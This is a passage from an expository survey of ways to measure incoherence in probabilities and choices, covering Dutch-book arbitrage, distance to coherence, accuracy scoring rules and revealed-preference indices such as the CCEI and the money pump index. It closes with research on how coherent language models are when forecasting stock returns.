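Selling more tickets on A reduces the first amount, and selling more on not-A reduces the second, so the trader does best by selling equal numbers of each. With half a ticket on each, the total stake is 1 and the trader makes 0.05 whatever happens, so the agent's arbitrage profit is 0.05. With a whole ticket on each, the trader makes 0.1, which is the agent's total betting loss.

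These numbers are also distances from coherence. To become coherent, the agent could lower both credences by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45. No coherent pair is closer if we measure distance by the largest change to either credence, so the distance is 0.05. If we instead add up the changes, the distance is 0.1.

The match is not a coincidence. Let p₁ to pₙ be any coherent set of credences, and imagine that they give the true probabilities. The trader's average profit would then be

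s₁ × (q₁ − p₁) + … + sₙ × (qₙ − pₙ)

The guaranteed profit can't exceed this average. If the stakes add up to at most 1, the average can't exceed the largest difference between a q and the corresponding p. If each stake is at most 1, it can't exceed the sum of the differences. This holds for every coherent set, including the nearest one, so no Dutch book can guarantee a profit greater than the distance to coherence. Linear programming duality implies that the best Dutch book guarantees exactly that much.

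De Bona and Finger proved both equalities, and credit Robert Nau with similar earlier results. Computer scientists had been measuring contradictions in databases of probabilities by distance, while philosophers measured incoherence by betting losses, and neither group paid much attention to the other. An advantage of the distance measure is that it suggests a repair as well as a score, although the repair need not be unique. If distance is the sum of the changes, an agent at 0.6 and 0.5 can reach coherence with the same total change by moving to 0.6 and 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.5, or anywhere between.

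The main practical difficulty is the number of possible outcomes. Thirty logically independent propositions can be true or false in more than a billion combinations, and the linear program has a constraint for each. Even deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But some methods include outcomes only as needed, and De Bona and Finger say these can handle thousands of probabilities.

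### Where the measures disagree

For a single proposition and its negation, the total betting loss is always twice the arbitrage profit, so the two measures rank agents in the same order. The rankings can differ when agents have credences about several subjects. Suppose one agent has a credence of 0.55 in each of A, not-A, B and not-B, where A and B are unrelated. Another has a credence of 0.56 in both A and not-A, but is coherent about B.

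| Credences | Arbitrage profit | Total betting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.55 about A, 0.55 and 0.55 about B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.56 and 0.56 about A, coherent about B | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The second agent is more incoherent by arbitrage profit but less incoherent by total betting loss. A trader with a fixed budget puts all of it on the agent's worst contradiction and gains nothing from the others. A trader who can bet only a little on each subject, but on as many subjects as they like, profits from every contradiction. Total betting loss is probably the better guide to the risks for a widely used AI system, because many people can make small bets with it on different subjects at once.

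Staffel prefers the total betting loss for a related reason. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.56 in both A and not-A, and 0.55 in both B and not-B, and then makes its credences about B coherent. Its arbitrage profit stays at 0.06, because that depends only on the larger contradiction, the one about A. Its total betting loss falls from 0.22 to 0.12. Staffel wanted a measure of how incoherent an agent is overall, and such a measure should fall when the agent removes one of its contradictions. However, the total betting loss tends to grow as we ask an agent about more subjects, so we can't use it to compare two systems unless we ask them the same questions.

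Staffel's original version allowed the trader to buy one ticket on a proposition, sell one, or do nothing. De Bona and Finger showed that this rule misses some incoherent agents. Suppose three switches are wired so that either one or all three are on. An agent has a credence of 0.5 that each switch is on and 0.3 that all three are. The expected number of switches that are on must equal 1 plus twice the probability that all three are, so the last credence should be 0.25. To exploit the mistake, a trader has to sell two tickets on "all three" for every ticket they buy on each switch, which the original rule doesn't allow. De Bona and Finger therefore let the trader buy or sell any fraction of a ticket up to 1. The trader can then sell one ticket on "all three", buy half a ticket on each switch, and make a guaranteed profit of 0.05.

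No measure can meet all three of the plausible requirements that De Bona and Finger consider: only coherent credences score zero, small changes in credences produce small changes in the score, and removing a credence that is in no minimal contradiction doesn't change the score. (A contradiction is minimal if removing any one of its credences resolves it.) Suppose an agent has credences of 0.51 in rain with wind, 0.5 in rain without wind, and 0.8 in rain. The first two contradict each other because they add up to more than 1. The third is consistent with either of them alone, so it isn't part of the only minimal contradiction. If the 0.51 falls gradually to 0.5, the first two become coherent, but they then imply that rain is certain, which contradicts the 0.8. A measure that was unaffected by the third credence until then would have to approach zero and suddenly jump. Betting losses and distances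 avoid the jump by giving up the third requirement, at least in this strict form. Researchers therefore can't calculate the incoherence of a large set of credences by finding its minimal contradictions and adding up their scores.

The measures so far also give an error of a given size the same weight wherever it falls between 0 and 1. An agent with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 has the same total betting loss, 0.02, as one with 0.91 and 0.11. Hess and Levine discuss an alternative based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It gives the same error more weight near 0 and 1, and by their approximation the second agent scores almost three times as high as the first. This may be preferable when an AI system estimates the chance of rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 3% matters more than the difference between 50%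 and 52%.

Hess and Levine also propose using such measures to study whether a language model has beliefs about a subject. Researchers can train simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate a credence from a model's internal state. If many probes give nearly coherent credences for a set of related statements, we might say that the model has beliefs about them. If the credences are far from coherent, the model may have no beliefs about them, or the probes may have failed to find its beliefs. So a high incoherence score does not always mean that an agent has contradictory beliefs.

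### Whether it is better to be less incoherent

It's clear why an agent would want to avoid Dutch books altogether, but less clear why it should want to be less incoherent if it will remain incoherent anyway. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) describes a general strategy for answering this question, which is to identify something valuable about perfect coherence and then find a distance such that moving closer to coherence delivers more of it. If the valuable thing is protection from Dutch books, the total betting loss meets this condition immediately, because the distance is the loss itself.

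Accuracy gives a reason for coherence that doesn't depend on bets. A scoring rule penalises an agent based on its credence and what actually happened. The rule is proper if an agent always minimises its expected penalty by reporting its real credence. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A gets a penalty of 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if A is true and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if A is false. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, its penalties would have been 0.405 and 0.605, which is 0.005 lower in each case.

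This generalises to every proper scoring rule. Each rule has a corresponding distance between two sets of credences, which for the Brier score is the sum of their squared differences. Hess and Levine restate a theorem by Predd and colleagues that the nearest coherent credences score better than the incoherent ones, whatever happens, by at least the distance between them. In the example, that distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

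No other credences could guarantee a larger improvement. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.55. Then credences of 0.55 and 0.45 have the best expected score, which beats that of the original credences by 0.005. Any other credences have a worse expected score, so they can't beat the original ones by more than 0.005 in both outcomes. The distance therefore also measures how much accuracy the agent could have gained for certain but didn't.

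This doesn't imply that less incoherent agents are more accurate. If A turns out to be true, an agent with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A gets a Brier penalty of 0.1, while a perfectly coherent agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 gets 0.72. To conclude that the second agent is still more rational, we need the further premise that giving up more guaranteed accuracy is worse. This premise has some appeal, since someone who turns down a certain gain of $90 seems to choose worse than someone who turns down a certain gain of $1, even if the first person ends up richer for other reasons. But this is an intuition about choices, and philosophers have not settled whether it also applies to beliefs.

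De Bona and Staffel did prove a result about particular changes to one agent's credences. As Babic (2021) explains in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, they showed that for every incoherent set of credences there is a less incoherent set that is more accurate whatever happens. The agent can find one by moving in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences, with distance measured by the corresponding scoring rule. Every step along this line reduces the agent's exposure to Dutch books and, provided that the scoring rule is convex, as the Brier score is, also improves accuracy. Reducing exposure is easier than improving accuracy, because a straight-line move towards any coherent credences, not just the nearest, reduces both the arbitrage profit and the total betting loss.

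Other moves do not guarantee better accuracy. If the agent with 0.6 and 0.5 moves to 0.9 and 0.1, it becomes perfectly coherent, but its Brier penalty rises from 0.61 to 1.62 if A is false. A developer who trained a model only to make its probabilities add up could easily make its forecasts worse.

Konek (2022) objects to using betting losses as a measure of practical value in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. Konek grants that an agent open to a Dutch book has credences that are needlessly bad at guiding action, but argues that the size of the Dutch book doesn't measure how bad they are. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, and so immune to Dutch books, yet we would much rather make decisions with the forecaster's credences.

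Konek's main example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The trader can buy a ticket on each for 0.40 in total and is certain to collect 1, so Joshua's arbitrage profit is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. The nearest coherent credences, by squared distance, are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving halfway towards them, to 0.35 and 0.35, lowers his arbitrage profit to 0.15, and so does moving halfway towards the true chances, to 0.2 and 0.5. But his expected Brier penalty, given the true chances, is 0.545 after the first move and 0.41 after the second.

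The first move can also lead him to a worse decision. Suppose Joshua must choose between an option that pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and one that costs him 1 if it lands heads and pays 6 if it lands tails. Given the true chances, the first is worth 3.8 on average and the second 4.6. If he relies on his credence in heads, he will choose the second only if that credence is below 1/3. He therefore chooses correctly at 0.2 but not at 0.35, even though the move halves his exposure to Dutch books.

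Konek instead proposes measuring how far an agent's choices fall short of the best available ones, averaged over all the two-option decisions it might face. The average can give more weight to likelier or more important decisions. This measure is a proper scoring rule, so the theorem by Predd and colleagues applies to it too. For any incoherent credences, some coherent credences guide action better whatever happens.

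The best rule for measuring accuracy may differ from the best rule for measuring guidance. For a proposition and its negation, Konek proves that if the two rules are similar enough, some small step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both scores. The Brier and logarithmic scores are similar enough, but the logarithmic and spherical scores are not. If an agent has credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, no step is guaranteed to improve both its logarithmic and spherical scores. Konek doesn't fully defend the assumption that the rules for accuracy and guidance will be similar.

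Even if Konek's objection is right, betting losses still measure exploitability, which is what the argument from exploitation is about. But the objection undermines any inference from a low score to good judgment. A planner with accurate but slightly contradictory probabilities will usually achieve more than one with coherent but badly mistaken probabilities. With credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails, Joshua would be open to a tiny Dutch book, but would still expect to do at least as well as someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in every two-option bet on the coin.

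### Learning from new evidence

All these measures describe an agent's credences at one moment, but agents also learn. Babic argues that learning can make a ranking of agents by incoherence depend on luck. For example, two agents might have opinions about a coin's chance θ of landing tails, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Each agent's opinion is a curve showing how much credence it gives to each value of θ, and the area under the curve should be 1. The first agent's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite area. The second agent's curve is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π, so the second agent is closer to coherence.

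The agents toss the coin once and update by multiplying their curves by the probability of the result. The second agent's area is about 1.57 whichever way the coin lands. The first agent's area is still infinite after tails, but after heads its curve becomes flat with an area of exactly 1, which makes this previously incoherent agent perfectly coherent. Neither agent did anything differently in the two cases, so Babic concludes that degrees of incoherence are a poor guide to how agents compare in rationality.

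The example depends heavily on how the agents update. Standard Bayesian updating also rescales the curve so that its area is 1. Babic leaves this step out because it would erase the incoherence under study. But without it, even a coherent agent can become incoherent by learning. An agent that starts with a flat curve of area 1 and sees the coin land tails ends up with an area of 1/2. The reversal therefore seems mainly a problem for this way of updating, and less so for the measures. It still shows that a theory of partial coherence needs its own account of learning.

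De Bona and Staffel give an example in which Jane and Clara both have credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. These are incoherent because the first two add up to 0.8, when they should add up to the credence in B, 0.9. Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in A if she learns that B is true, while Clara plans to have 0.3. Both would then be coherent, but Jane's plan seems to fit better with what they believed before, because they both considered A and not-A equally likely given B.

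To capture the difference, De Bona and Staffel treat an agent's plans for updating as part of its credences and measure how much a trader could win by betting with it both before and after it learns. Jane and Clara each already have a total betting loss of 0.1. Jane's plan adds nothing to it, because she could become coherent by raising each of her first two credences by 0.05, and her plan would then be exactly right. No change that small would make Clara's plan right, so it exposes her to a larger loss. Their rule, tolerant conditionalization, is to choose the plan that adds the least incoherence. For a coherent agent, it gives the same result as ordinary Bayesian updating. The trader has to know the agent's plan in advance, which is hard with a person but may be easier with a language model, since anyone with access to a copy can show it the evidence first and see how it responds. De Bona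 and Staffel intend the rule as a standard for judging updates, and leave open how an incoherent reasoner would meet it.

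## Measures of inconsistent choices

An agent can have perfectly coherent credences and still have cyclic preferences, so we need separate measures of how consistent its choices are. Economists developed several such measures to study shoppers. They can't observe a shopper's preferences directly, but they can use purchases at different prices as evidence. Economists have known since the 1960s which patterns of purchases could come from maximising a utility function, and later work measures how inconsistent the other patterns are.

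### Revealed preference

Suppose an agent buys two goods. When the first costs 2 and the second costs 1, it buys four units of the first and two of the second, a bundle written (4, 2). When the prices are swapped, it buys (2, 4). Each purchase costs 10, and each time the other bundle would have cost only 8.

The first purchase reveals a preference for (4, 2) over (2, 4), because the agent could afford (2, 4) and didn't choose it. If the agent always wants more, this preference must be strict, since it could have bought (2, 4) and spent the remaining 2 on extra goods. But the second purchase reveals a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2). No utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain both purchases.

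The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to longer cycles. Buying a bundle reveals a preference for it over every bundle that cost no more at the time, and a strict preference for it over every bundle that cost less. Purchases violate GARP if these preferences form a cycle with at least one strict preference.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies about such data. As Echenique (2019) sets out the theorem in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, the following statements about a finite set of purchases are either all true or all false:

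- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some locally non-satiated utility function explains them, which means a function under which every bundle has a better one close by.
- Some strictly increasing and concave utility function explains them.
- We can give each purchase k a utility Vₖ and a positive number λₖ such that, for every two purchases j and k, Vₖ ≤ Vⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of bundle k − cost of bundle j), with both costs at j's prices.

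In the example, the difference in cost is −2 both times. The last condition therefore requires V₂ ≤ V₁ − 2λ₁ and V₁ ≤ V₂ − 2λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

Non-satiation is essential here because a utility function that gives every bundle the same value is consistent with any purchases. Similarly, some utility function is consistent with the behavior of a creature that only twitches.

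### Grading a violation

A single careless purchase can violate GARP, so economists also want to know how serious a violation is. The most widely used measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. We multiply every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 before working out what the agent could have afforded. A smaller e removes some revealed preferences, and the CCEI is the largest e that leaves no contradiction. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget. If e is above 0.8, each rejected bundle still costs less than the reduced budget and the contradiction remains, so the CCEI is 0.8.

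Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead calculate what an imaginary trader could make. The trader buys (4, 2) for 8 when the prices are (1, 2) and sells it to the agent for 10 when they are (2, 1). The trader also buys (2, 4) for 8 at prices (2, 1) and sells it for 10 at prices (1, 2). The money pump index is the trader's profit divided by the agent's spending:

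(2 + 2) / (10 + 10) = 4/20 = 0.2

Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 finding the largest set of purchases that are consistent with each other. Here we must drop one of the two, so their index, the share of purchases we keep, is 1/2. The index applies to any kind of choice, even where there are no prices, but it doesn't measure how large a contradiction is. An agent that could have saved a penny on each purchase can get the same score as one that could have saved half its budget.

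*Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016) proposes the minimum cost index, which accounts for both the number of violations and their size. Each revealed preference has a strength, the amount the agent would have saved by buying the other bundle. The index is the smallest total strength of the preferences we must ignore to break every cycle, divided by total spending. In the example, ignoring either preference breaks the cycle, and each has a strength of 2, so the index is 2/20 = 0.1.

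Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose the swaps index, which also works without prices. For a given ranking of the options, we count how many available options rank above the chosen one in each choice, then average these counts. The swaps index is the smallest average that any ranking gives. If we treat the two bundles as the only options, any ranking puts the chosen bundle first for one purchase and second for the other, so the index is 0.5. The measure is more informative with longer menus. An otherwise consistent agent that once picks the worst of ten options scores nine times as high as one that once picks the second best, provided such slips are rare in the data, whereas the Houtman–Maks index is the same for both. The ranking that gives the smallest average is also a best guess at the agent's real ranking, which helps show what an inconsistent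 agent is after.

### Reading the numbers

Many studies describe a CCEI of 0.8 as a sign that the agent wastes 20% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies some goal the agent could have achieved for less, but no utility function fits the agent's choices. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index more carefully. Whatever well-behaved utility function we attribute to the agent, it could have saved about 20% on at least one purchase and been as well off. Under some utility function, it could not have saved materially more than that on any purchase.

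In the example, any utility function must rank one bundle at least as high as the other. If (4, 2) is at least as good as (2, 4), the agent spent 10 on its second purchase when 8 would have been enough. But it may have wasted nothing on the first purchase, in which case it wasted only about 2 of the 20 it spent in total, or a tenth.

The CCEI also doesn't measure how often an agent contradicts itself. In one of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each have two sets of preferences, one that puts 90% of spending into the first good and one that puts 90% into the second. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Alice seems much more consistent, but both have a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index distinguishes them, because we need to drop only one of Alice's ten purchases but five of Bob's. In another example, the CCEI rises as an agent's two sets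 of preferences move further apart.

An agent that violates GARP can still have a CCEI of 1, the same as a perfectly consistent agent, if the violation depends on a tie in cost. Suppose our agent buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) as before, but its second purchase is (3, 3) at prices (1, 1). The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (4, 2), since the agent spent 10 when (3, 3) would have cost 9. The second reveals a weak preference for (3, 3), since both bundles cost 6. These preferences violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount breaks the tie and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1.

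The table compares this case with the original example and with one that Echenique uses.

| Purchases | CCEI | Money pump index | Houtman–Maks | Minimum cost index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) at prices (2, 1); (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1); (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (4, 2) at prices (2, 1); (3, 3) at prices (1, 1) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0 |

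The money pump index adds up every saving in a cycle, while the CCEI depends only on the smallest proportional saving, where the cycle is easiest to break. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases that have a CCEI of 1, the score for full consistency, even though their money pump index can be made as close as we like to 1, its most inconsistent value.

But a small change in one choice can make the money pump index jump. If the agent in the last row had bought (3.99, 2.02) instead of (4, 2), it would have spent the same amount. But that bundle would have cost 6.01 at the second set of prices, just over the agent's budget, so there would be no violation and the index would drop from 0.06 to 0. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) considers such jumps a drawback for training a model on the score, and prefers to keep the CCEI and avoid ties. Exact ties have a probability of zero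 if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the agent always spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on its own prices and budget. The CCEI then equals 1 only when the choices satisfy GARP.

Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that the correlation between consistency and a trait such as income or education can change sign depending on whether we measure inconsistency in dollars or as a percentage of spending, though experimental data are less sensitive to this choice of units. Echenique recommends reporting several measures side by side. That seems wise for AI systems too, since one model may be more consistent than another on some indices but not on others.

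### The cost of computing

The CCEI is easy to calculate. We try a value of e, check GARP, and move up or down until we find the boundary. The money pump index is much harder to calculate because each cycle has its own value, and the usual summary is the mean or median over every cycle that violates GARP. Echenique and colleagues studied the grocery purchases of 494 American households over two years, divided into 26 periods. One household's 26 purchases can form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved that computing the exact mean or median is hard in general, so researchers have mostly relied on short cycles.

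*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) uses a sample of cycles instead of the full count. The method puts the n purchases in a random order and forms a cycle from each run of neighbouring purchases by linking the last back to the first. It also forms a cycle from each pair of purchases that are not neighbours. Each ordering gives (n − 1)² cycles, or 625 for 26 purchases, and a computer can quickly check which of them violate GARP. Short cycles appear in more orderings than long ones, so the method gives them less weight. With enough random orderings, the weighted average approaches the true mean.

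For the 396 households that violated GARP, Kader's estimates averaged 0.0607. The earlier shortcut of counting only cycles of up to four purchases gives 0.0610, so it introduced little error. The sampling method would work poorly on data whose only violations were in very long cycles, because a random ordering would rarely produce one.

### Whether a random chooser would pass

A high score means little if almost any agent would get it. If an agent's second budget is larger at the same prices, and it spends everything both times, it can't violate GARP whatever it buys. The two budgets in the main example are only slightly better. If an agent picks a random point on each budget line, it violates GARP only when it buys more than 10/3 units of the more expensive good both times. This has a 1/3 chance of happening on each purchase and a 1/9 chance on both, so an agent with no preferences passes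 eight times out of nine.

Similar budgets also limit how low the CCEI can go. An agent that always spends its whole budget on the more expensive good scores 0.5 when the prices are 2 and 1, and 0.91 when they are 1.1 and 1, even though its behaviour is equally perverse in both cases. Any fixed pass mark is therefore arbitrary, including the 0.95 that the economist Hal Varian once suggested for what he called "sentimental reasons".

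The usual remedy is to compare people's choices with simulated random choices on the same budgets. In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) did this for 977 households in the Denver area, using an early version of their minimum cost index. On average, they had to ignore revealed preferences worth only 0.16% of a household's spending to make its purchases consistent. Random choosers would also have scored low, averaging 0.45%, and Dean and Martin concluded that the households were only moderately more rational than chance.

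Random choosers are not a complete safeguard, because Echenique shows that two tests can be equally hard for them and still give different results for an agent with unstable preferences. In his example there are three goods, and in each period one of them costs a tenth as much as each of the others. The agent spends nearly everything on the second good in the first period and nearly everything on the third in the next. If the third good is cheap in the first period and the second good is cheap in the next, the agent has a CCEI of about 0.2. If the first good is cheap in the next period instead, the agent doesn't violate GARP. Random choosers do equally well on both tests, since one is the other with the goods relabelled. A tester who cares about a particular kind of instability should therefore simulate agents that have it.

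### Choices between pairs

Many outcomes that matter for AI safety have no natural price, so researchers often ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They generally asked each question ten times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

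One measure of consistency is the chance that the answers about three random outcomes form a cycle. Let p(A, B) be the probability that the agent picks A over B. If its answers are independent, the probability of a cycle is

p(A, B) × p(B, C) × p(C, A) + p(B, A) × p(C, B) × p(A, C)

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) averages this over 1,000 triples. It takes the probabilities directly from the model's output, which avoids repeated questions.

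The cycle probability mixes up two kinds of inconsistency, as three imaginary agents illustrate.

| Agent | Picks A over B | Picks B over C | Picks C over A | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Noisy, but ranks A above B above C | 70% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Noisy, with cyclic preferences | 70% | 70% | 70% | 37% |

The second agent has a consistent ranking but still produces a cycle in 15% of trials. Another agent could never vary its answers and have a fixed cycle in 15% of triples. A researcher who asks about each pair only once can't tell the two agents apart. The difference matters because a trader can reliably exploit only the fixed cycles.

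Repeating the questions distinguishes the agent with fixed cycles from the noisy agent. The agent with fixed cycles gives the same answers each time, while the noisy agent sometimes changes its choice, and its majority choices gradually settle on the order A, B, C. If the noisy agent chooses one option in a pair 70% of the time, asking about that pair ten times is usually enough to identify the option it favors. The other option wins a majority in only about 5% of such sets of ten, and the two tie in about 10%.

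Averaging repeated answers can also hide a pattern. A model that always picks the option listed first is completely predictable, but it seems to choose at random if each order is used half the time. To distinguish this habit from indifference, researchers have to look at the results for each order separately before averaging them.

Another approach is to fit a random-utility model, which allows for noise from the start. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, an option's utility is not a fixed number. It varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², following a normal distribution, and the agent picks whichever option has the higher utility at the time. The probability of choosing x over y is then

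P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Researchers look for the means and variances that best match the observed choices, and test how well the result predicts the agent's answers. A good fit suggests that one underlying scale accounts for them.

The noisy agent with a ranking fits this model. If all variances are 1 and mean utility falls by 0.74 from A to B and again from B to C, the formula gives 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 85% for A over C. The agent with cyclic preferences doesn't fit. With equal variances, the model's best fit gives all three options the same mean and predicts 50% for every pair. Those predictions fit the agent with no preferences perfectly, so a good fit is impressive only if the agent also chooses decisively. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a rough indicator of completeness. This is open to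 doubt, since an agent that can't compare an egg and an album might still name the album every time it is forced to choose.

The power of a cycle test also depends on how far apart the options are in utility. If the noisy agent's options were about four times as far apart, its cycle probability would fall from 15% to about 0.05%, even with the same amount of noise. A list that contains both kayaks and asteroid strikes has many easy comparisons, so a low cycle rate partly reflects the choice of outcomes. Reporting cycles separately for triples whose options are close in estimated utility would be more informative.

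### Testing beliefs and preferences together

An agent could pass every test described so far without being an expected utility maximiser. GARP requires only that some utility function over bundles explains the agent's choices, whereas expected utility requires that one set of probabilities and one utility function for money together explain every bet.

Suppose an agent can buy rain tickets, which pay 3 dollars if it rains tomorrow, and dry tickets, which pay 3 dollars if it doesn't. On one occasion rain tickets cost 2 dollars and dry tickets cost 1, and the agent spends 10 dollars on four rain tickets and two dry ones. On another occasion the prices are swapped, and the agent, with the same information about the weather, spends 20 dollars on four rain tickets and eight dry ones.

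These purchases satisfy GARP. The second bundle would have cost 16 dollars at the first set of prices, more than the agent had, so there is no cycle and the CCEI is 1. But the purchases require conflicting beliefs if an extra dollar is worth no more to the agent when it is richer. The first time, the agent arranged to have more money if it rained, even though that money cost twice as much. This makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as no rain. By the same reasoning, its second purchase makes sense only if it thinks no rain is at least twice as likely as rain.

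Federico Echenique and Kota Saito turned this reasoning into a general test in 2015. We pair payoffs from the agent's purchases, putting the larger payoff first, and look for sets of pairs in which each state of the world comes first as often as it comes second, and so does each purchase. For every pair, we divide the price of money in the first state by its price in the second. The choices fit expected utility with a concave utility function if and only if the ratios in every such set multiply to at most 1. We don't need to know the probabilities of the states, because they cancel out when each state comes first and second equally often. In the ticket example, the two pairs are 12 over 6 dollars and 24 over 12 dollars, and the price ratios multiply to 2 × 2 = 4, so the choices fail the test.

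People often fail this test after passing the weaker one. In laboratory experiments and a survey of the American public, *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) found that most subjects' choices were consistent with some utility function. The subjects also bought less of what became more expensive, but not by enough to fit expected utility. A model's high CCEI is therefore weak evidence that it maximises expected utility, which is the claim the argument from exploitation needs.

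However, failing the test is not always a defect, because the test assumes that the agent doesn't enjoy risk, that money is worth the same to it whether or not it rains, and that it doesn't mind betting on unknown odds. Many people do mind unknown odds, and some would want a cautious AI system to mind them too. Economists have similar tests for some of the broader theories that relax these assumptions.

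### Scores for evaluation and training

Andrews proposes using three of these tests to evaluate and train AI models. A computer generates problems, such as sets of related events, shopping budgets or bets at various prices, and calculates a penalty from the model's answers. The penalty is the arbitrage profit for stated probabilities and 1 − CCEI for purchases. For bets, Andrews adapts the Echenique–Saito test by counting one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number e. The penalty is then 1 minus the largest e at which the agent passes. In the ticket example, the larger payoff is twice the smaller one in both pairs, so the contradiction disappears once e falls to 0.5, and the penalty is 0.5.

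None of this requires human feedback or knowledge of the right answers, so a developer could run it at very large scale. Because each theorem works in both directions, a model with zero penalty has passed every test of that kind of rationality that its answers allow, though the tie problem needs the random prices described earlier. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since a model playing a cautious retiree and a model playing a speculator needn't agree. The batch should also include rewordings of the same problem, and contradictions between them should count, which settles in advance which options are the same. When Andrews wrote, nobody seemed to have tried the joint test of beliefs and preferences on a language model.

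A developer who trained a model this way would apply the kind of outside pressure towards coherence that Grace describes, without deciding what the model should value. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy all the axioms with terrible beliefs and goals, and presents the penalties as an addition to other training methods. A model could also learn to satisfy the axioms by following a simple rule that ignores what it is buying. An agent that splits every budget equally between the goods on offer never violates GARP, and if it also splits its bets equally between rain and no rain, it passes the joint test. Its penalty would be zero on both.

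## Experiments on the probabilities language models state

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths found that several families of language models state systematically incoherent probabilities, as Andrews recounts. Later experiments have measured how large the incoherence is. In the most direct of these, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast stock returns and calculated the arbitrage profit, the largest gain per unit staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

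### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar chose two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, the model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, in units of their standard deviation, but not the company's name. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Alone or combined, these ranges form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "below 0". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, as if 14 different users had asked. Including all the variations described below, they collected 365,100 answers.

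In one particularly incoherent set, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to a return from −1 to 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is too high by 0.0334. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each of the narrower ranges for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the wider range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third on one of the narrower ranges and pays out a third on the wider one. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, the trader keeps the difference of 0.01113.

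The three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model may have counted how many of the 60 past days fell in each range and been off by two.

The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The mean profit from betting against it was 0.002067, or about a fifth of a cent for every dollar staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places can explain at most 0.00005. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less coherent. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, with a mean profit of 0.1994, about the same as the profit from betting against someone with a credence of 0.7 in both an event and its negation.

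Little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence seems to come from chance. Andrews and Sarkar asked it every question five times, and 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. When they averaged the answers before scoring them, the profit fell only modestly. If they are right that randomness is not the main cause, a trader who finds one of these contradictions can usually expect to find it again.

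The other 5% could still matter, because one stray answer can make a whole set of 14 incoherent. If the unstable answers were spread evenly across the data, about half of the stock-days would contain at least one. Averaging the answers might not reveal this. If one run has a profit of 0.01 and the other four have none, the mean profit is 0.002, and the profit from the averaged answers is usually about the same. Scoring only the stock-days on which all 14 answers were stable would show how much the unstable answers matter.

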